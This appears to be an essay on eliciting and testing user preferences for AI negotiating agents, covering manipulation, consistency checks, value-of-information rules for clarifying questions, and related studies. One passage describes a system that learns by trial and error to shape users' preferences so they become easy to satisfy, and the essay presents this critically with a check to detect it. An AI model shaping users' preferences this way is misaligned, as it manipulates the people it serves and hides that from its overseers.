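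A negotiator's role already comes with duties. A good human negotiator doesn't lie to the other side, passes on serious offers, follows her instructions and puts her client's interests before her own. These duties apply whether the client has just read tough samples or courteous ones. They also protect the manager, whose interests aren't reflected in the new hire's marks. OpenAI includes a similar idea under care, another of its five values, which covers following relevant social and professional norms.

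On this view, the agent should pay more attention to her reasons than to her verdicts. Suppose she wrote "I'm worried they'll think I'm a pushover" after the tough samples and "I'll be working with this person for years" after the courteous ones. Her verdicts conflict, but both reasons could be true, and an agent that took both seriously would hold firm on salary and stay pleasant about it. A system that kept only her yes-or-no marks wouldn't have the information to do this.

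However, reasons can be as unstable as preferences. Some of Wu's workers, for example, praised responses they had rejected. A reason helps only if it refers to something that can be checked, such as how long she will work with the manager, and if she still thinks it matters when she can't see the samples.

Roles also leave a lot open. Professional standards exclude lying and insults, but excellent negotiators can be tough or courteous. Someone still has to choose among the acceptable styles, and the new hire has a better claim to do so than a committee that has never met her.

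### Help and manipulation

These approaches all let the designer influence the user, so each needs a way to tell helpful influence from manipulation. The table applies the approaches to a system that shows the new hire only tough samples.

| Approach | The samples help her if | The samples manipulate her if |
|---|---|---|
| Taking her at her word | she knows how they were selected and can ask for others | they hide alternatives or make it harder to change her mind |
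| Removing errors | they bring her closer to her error-free choice | they exploit an error |
| Building well | they leave no important option or consequence out of her view | they omit what would have changed her answer |
| Governing change | they move her little and slowly, without misleading her | they move her far or fast, or give her false beliefs |
| Reasons and roles | they raise points that a loyal adviser would raise | they serve someone else's interests |

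Whether showing these samples is manipulative depends partly on why the system shows them. If the designer simply thought they were typical, the choice was careless and fails any reasonable design standard, but few people would call it manipulation. Suppose instead that the company earns a percentage of the final salary and chose the samples so that users would ask for tough agents. A loyal adviser wouldn't choose samples for that reason, even if each one was accurate and the new hire's preference shifted only slightly.

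In a third case, nobody chooses the samples. The system learns by trial and error that users who see tough negotiations later give their agents higher ratings, perhaps because toughness is easy to deliver. The company had no motive that it could disclose, and it may not know what the system has learned. Checking against limits on influence can detect this case because the limits depend on how far users' preferences move, not on what anyone intended. Kanwal and Tran point out that without such a check, a system that satisfies people's stated preferences looks the same whether it respects those preferences or has shaped them to be easy to satisfy.

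Removing errors is the least helpful approach here, because if the new hire has no error-free choice between toughness and courtesy, no selection of samples can lead her away from one. Before applying their rule, Bernheim and Rangel would exclude decisions in which someone confuses or manipulates the chooser, but the designer then needs another way to recognise manipulation.

The size of a shift is an imperfect guide too. A mentor who persuades the new hire to stop underselling herself might move her further than any set of samples, and most people would call that good advice. The mentor, unlike the fee-earning company, can openly explain what she is doing and why. Openness alone doesn't make an influence harmless, since an anchor might still affect a user who knows about it. But a designer who would be unwilling to tell the new hire why she is seeing these three negotiations has good reason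 to choose different ones, even without knowing what she wanted beforehand.

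## How to test a short specification before acting on it

A designer may not be able to find out what the new hire wanted beforehand, but can test how easily her answers change. If she marked her three negotiations at random, she will mark them differently next week. If the first sample set her standard, starting with a different sample will change that standard. If the language model supplied most of the goal, changing her marks will barely change the agent. By changing one thing at a time, the designer can see which explanation fits the results.

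### Seven checks on one negotiator

Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking annotators' answers by repeating an item, rewording it, reversing the order of its options, and comparing answers to different items about the same value. For yes-or-no marks, a person's score on a check is the share of items she answers the same way both times. The table adapts and extends their list for the new hire, who would write a sentence about what she wants before reading any samples.

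| Check | What the new hire does | What steady answers count against |
|---|---|---|
| Offer "no preference" | Marks eight negotiations yes, no or no preference | Non-attitudes, since she could have declined to judge |
| Repeat after a delay | Marks the same eight a week later without seeing her old marks | Random error and non-attitudes |
| Reorder | Starts the later session with a different negotiation | Anchoring on the first sample |
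| Reword | Judges whether Alice was "flexible" instead of "versatile" | Non-attitudes that follow the wording |
| Change the format | Ranks the negotiations instead of marking them | Anchoring on an arbitrary line between yes and no |
| Replace the examples | Marks eight new negotiations by different agents | Anchoring on the original set |
| Watch the agent | Sees the trained agent bargain and objects where it goes wrong | The language model's own assumptions |

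Three marks are too few for these checks, because someone who tossed a coin for each mark would repeat all three one time in eight. Even eight marks aren't decisive, because a coin-tosser would repeat at least six of them 14% of the time, while someone with a real preference who reports it correctly 80% of the time would repeat that many only 50% of the time. Failing one check is therefore weak evidence that the user has no preference, and the designer should look for a pattern across several. The eight should also include some negotiations she is likely to reject, since a user who says yes to everything would otherwise pass.

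"No preference" can mean that the new hire doesn't mind or that she can't tell yet. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they were imagining buying. Participants could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation, and all of them asked for help at least once. Requests for examples led to a stated preference 85% of the time, and requests for explanations 75%. The new hire should therefore be able to answer either "I don't mind" or "I can't tell yet." If she picks the second, the designer can help her form a view, but should then check it with different examples.

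Reordering the samples is a weak test on a single user, because she can see her first sample only once. Ariely and colleagues also found that a first anchor can outlast later ones. Replacing the whole set of samples is a stronger test. The designer can prompt one judge with the user's marks on the old samples and another with her marks on the new ones, then compare their verdicts on the same hundred negotiations. If the verdicts differ, the new samples may have anchored her differently or taught her something, and her written reasons may show which.

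The user should watch both her agent and one trained on a stranger's marks, and compare them without knowing which is which. Neither agent should be labeled "yours", because some of Wu's workers defended choices they hadn't made.

The designer can also test the language model without taking up the user's time. If the model gives new negotiations the same labels after the designer removes the user's marks from the prompt, those labels probably came mostly from the model's own assumptions. Reversing the marks should also reverse many of the labels.

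The designer can save the user effort by changing the order, wording and date all at once. If her marks stay the same, one extra session is enough to test all three. The designer needs to separate the causes only if her marks change.

### Two users

Suppose Dana and Marek both want a versatile negotiator. The figures are invented.

| Check | Dana | Marek |
|---|---|---|
| Same marks an hour later | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
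| Same marks a week later, in a new order | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Same marks after rewording | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Pairs ranked as the marks imply | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Answers of "no preference" | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Agreement between judges using the old and new samples | 93% | 58% |
| Prefers own agent to a stranger's | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| What the agent should do | Follow the learned reward, and ask about situations unlike the samples | Act only on what stayed the same, and ask before any step that is hard to undo |

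Within one session, nobody could tell Dana and Marek apart. Marek even feels sure of his answers, since he hardly uses "no preference".

If Marek rejected insulting negotiators every time, the agent can treat that preference as settled. If his answers changed, the system should tell him so, and the agent should start courteously to keep his options open. If he then asks for a tough agent, it should bargain hard.

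Ghafouri and colleagues suggest combining a person's scores by averaging them or by taking the lowest. The lowest is more useful here because an average can hide a weak score. A user who scores 100% on three checks and 50% on rewording averages 88%, which hides how much the wording affects her. But with so few items, one score may be low by chance, so the designer should repeat a failed check before relying on the result.

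### What steady answers can hide

Dana could pass every check while consistently misreading the criterion. For example, she might take "versatile" to mean never repeating an offer, when the designer means willing to compromise. The designer can test for this with a negotiation in which Alice asks for a little less each time but never gives up the hat. Dana's reason for her mark would probably show how she understands the word.

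She might also have invented her standard in the first session and kept it, practicing it with each later check. A standard that appears in the sentence she wrote beforehand can't have come from the samples, but one missing from that sentence might still predate them.

Even a stable, long-standing preference may not apply to the case at hand. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) gave eight language models the same preference and request in two situations, only one of which called for using the preference. In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee is at a market with just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the urn's coffee when picking from four written replies, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop.

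Across the eight models, both answers in a pair were appropriate only 3.6% to 18.3% of the time. These figures exclude answers that offered a suggestion for each possibility, which some users would find helpful, but the models clearly tended to apply a preference everywhere. The new hire may want firmness with a large company but not with a charity that publishes its pay scale, and repeating her marks on the original samples would not reveal this difference.

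### Acting under several candidate rewards

An agent can keep several interpretations of the new hire's marks and give each a probability. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance she mainly wants goodwill and a 40% chance she mainly wants salary. The manager has made a final offer, and the agent can accept or threaten to walk away.

| Action | Value if she wants goodwill | Value if she wants salary | Expected value |
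|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 6 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Threaten to walk away | −10 | 8 | −2.8 |

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a rule for deciding whether to ask her first. The value of acting now is that of the best available action:

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

Here b(θ) is the probability of goal θ, and U(θ, a) is the value of action a if θ is her goal. The value of a question q is how much better the agent expects to do after hearing the answer:

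VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b after y) − V(b)

The sum runs over the possible answers y, and p(y) is the probability of each. The agent asks her the question when this value outweighs the burden of interrupting her. If her answer is fully reliable, the agent will accept 60% of the time and threaten 40% of the time, for an average of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.8. The question is worth 6.8 − 4.4 = 2.4. Asking whether to open an email with "Hi" or "Dear" would be worth almost nothing, even if the agent were just as uncertain about her taste. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) similarly proposes that people ask each other for clarification when their best available action risks a large loss compared with what full information would allow.

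Unstable answers make questions much less valuable. If the new hire's answer has a 90% chance of being right, whichever goal she has, the question is worth 1.2. At 80% it is worth nothing, because even if she said she wanted salary, the agent would rate the two actions equally, so her answer could never give it a reason to change its plan. The rule also assumes that she already has a goal before she answers. If she forms one while answering, the calculation measures how well the agent will serve that new goal, but not whether asking was good for her.

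Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues used a similar rule for an agent that cooked for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk (*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, 2026). The agent satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when its prompt included examples of other users. An agent trained to ask questions asked about five times as many questions but satisfied only 44% of the preferences. In a separate question-answering task, the agent asked less when users could easily correct its answers.

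The agent can draft an email and let the new hire correct it, but it should ask her before making a threat, because she can't correct a threat after the manager has read it. The agent in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) asks questions when an instruction is ambiguous and uses corrections to update its stored preferences after a mistake. Corrections are especially useful when the agent is confident but wrong, because it won't ask.

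An agent's probabilities can account correctly for random error and still miss the effect of a biased question. In simulations for *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), ranges that should have contained a user's true weights 90% of the time did so 88.9% of the time after ten comparisons and 89.2% after 25. But the simulated users answered exactly as the method assumed, with no shift caused by the questions.

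Keeping several rewards also helps limit optimisation. The designer can stop training once the agent's scores improve under some candidate rewards but not others, and ask the new hire to mark some of the agent's latest negotiations. Training harder against unstable marks would, as Ghafouri and colleagues put it, produce a model "fit more tightly to our measurement error".

The specification should stay open to revision after training, too. Bai and colleagues let six people write rubrics for their own kinds of writing, use them to get feedback, and then revise them. Their tool explains why a piece of writing received its score and not a higher one. A similar page could show the new hire the agent's current standard, her original marks and the reason for each recent decision. With her marks beside the standard, she could more easily notice if it misstates them.

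### What happens when a system asks

People seem to want agents to act differently when a preference is uncertain. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026), annotators chose between replies in 500 conversations. When a user had clearly stated a preference, 90.4% of choices favoured a reply that acted on it. When the preference had become uncertain, only 8.5% did, and 82% favoured a reply that asked for more information, checked the preference or offered options. The annotators were judging other people's conversations, so they didn't have to answer the extra questions themselves.

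When the preference was uncertain, eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, still acted mainly on the old preference in 59% of their replies. In these cases, they chose a suitable reply from four options 82% of the time but wrote one only 37% of the time. A designer therefore can't assume that a model that can recognise a good question will ask one.

Asking users clarifying questions can also make them less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Half answered two clarifying questions before seeing the assistant's recommendation. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke a stated requirement, for example by scheduling an installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

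| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted unchanged, all recommendations | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged, recommendations with an error | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the answers had made the recommendations fit people's preferences better. But people who answered questions were less likely to point out an error in a part of the decision they had been asked about (23%) than in another part (37%). Perhaps they assumed the assistant had understood the part they answered questions about. This is a problem for the last of the seven checks, because after answering many questions about versatility, the new hire may approve an agent she would otherwise have objected to. She should therefore watch it on another day, with her original sentence in front of her.

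Focused questions have a similar drawback. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people compare ways for a simulated robot to carry coffee. Telling them which feature the robot was unsure about, such as its distance from a person, improved the reward it learned and made the comparisons easier. But the researchers had assigned the goals, and some participants felt constrained. One wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, the benefit peaked after a few questions and then declined, because answers about that feature alone don't show how to balance it against the rest. If a system tells the new hire to focus on concessions, it may learn what she thinks of them but overestimate how much they matter to her.

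Systems can also ask a few questions and infer a user's other preferences from patterns in a population. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated users, with five questions each, in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*. The resulting answers were 80.8% aligned with the users' preferences, compared with 68.5% for a system that had learned what to ask by reinforcement learning. The new hire should be able to see which preferences came from her and which the system inferred. Asking more questions doesn't guarantee a better result. Bose and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which 29% of attempts to elicit preferences left the response less aligned than a generic one.

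None of these experiments measured whether the questions changed what people wanted. Saracay and colleagues come closest by building a shopping benchmark around simulated users who construct preferences during a conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received the full preferences at the start, but led these users to it only 27.6% of the time. However, each user has a target item from the beginning, and its features determine every preference the user can form. The users therefore discover preferences rather than construct them, and a bad example can't lead them to want the wrong thing.

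### Who should bear the cost

The full set of checks would require about 45 judgments from the new hire. At a minute each, they would take 45 minutes, although the specification was supposed to need only three marks. Tired users give worse answers, and other tasks may need the same person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) addresses the second problem by letting an agent keep working while it waits for a reply. For a second-hand lamp, the designer could run only the tests that don't involve the user and let her reject the final deal. For a salary, it may be worth asking the user to do two short sessions of checks.

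The more serious problem is that each check may lead the user to settle on a standard because of the questions. The designer can avoid much of this by testing the elicitation procedure on many users instead of testing each user repeatedly. Suppose 200 people who want a versatile negotiator each mark three samples, and the designer randomly gives half of them samples from tough agents and the other half samples from courteous ones. If the two groups end up with similar agents, the choice of samples probably matters little for most people, and later users can mark three samples without a long test. If the groups' agents differ, the designer learns how much the samples shift people's results on average and can start showing everyone both kinds.

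Each person in this experiment has to answer at most three questions. But the experiment can't show which users the samples swayed, so an agent still has to ask the person it works for before threatening to walk away.
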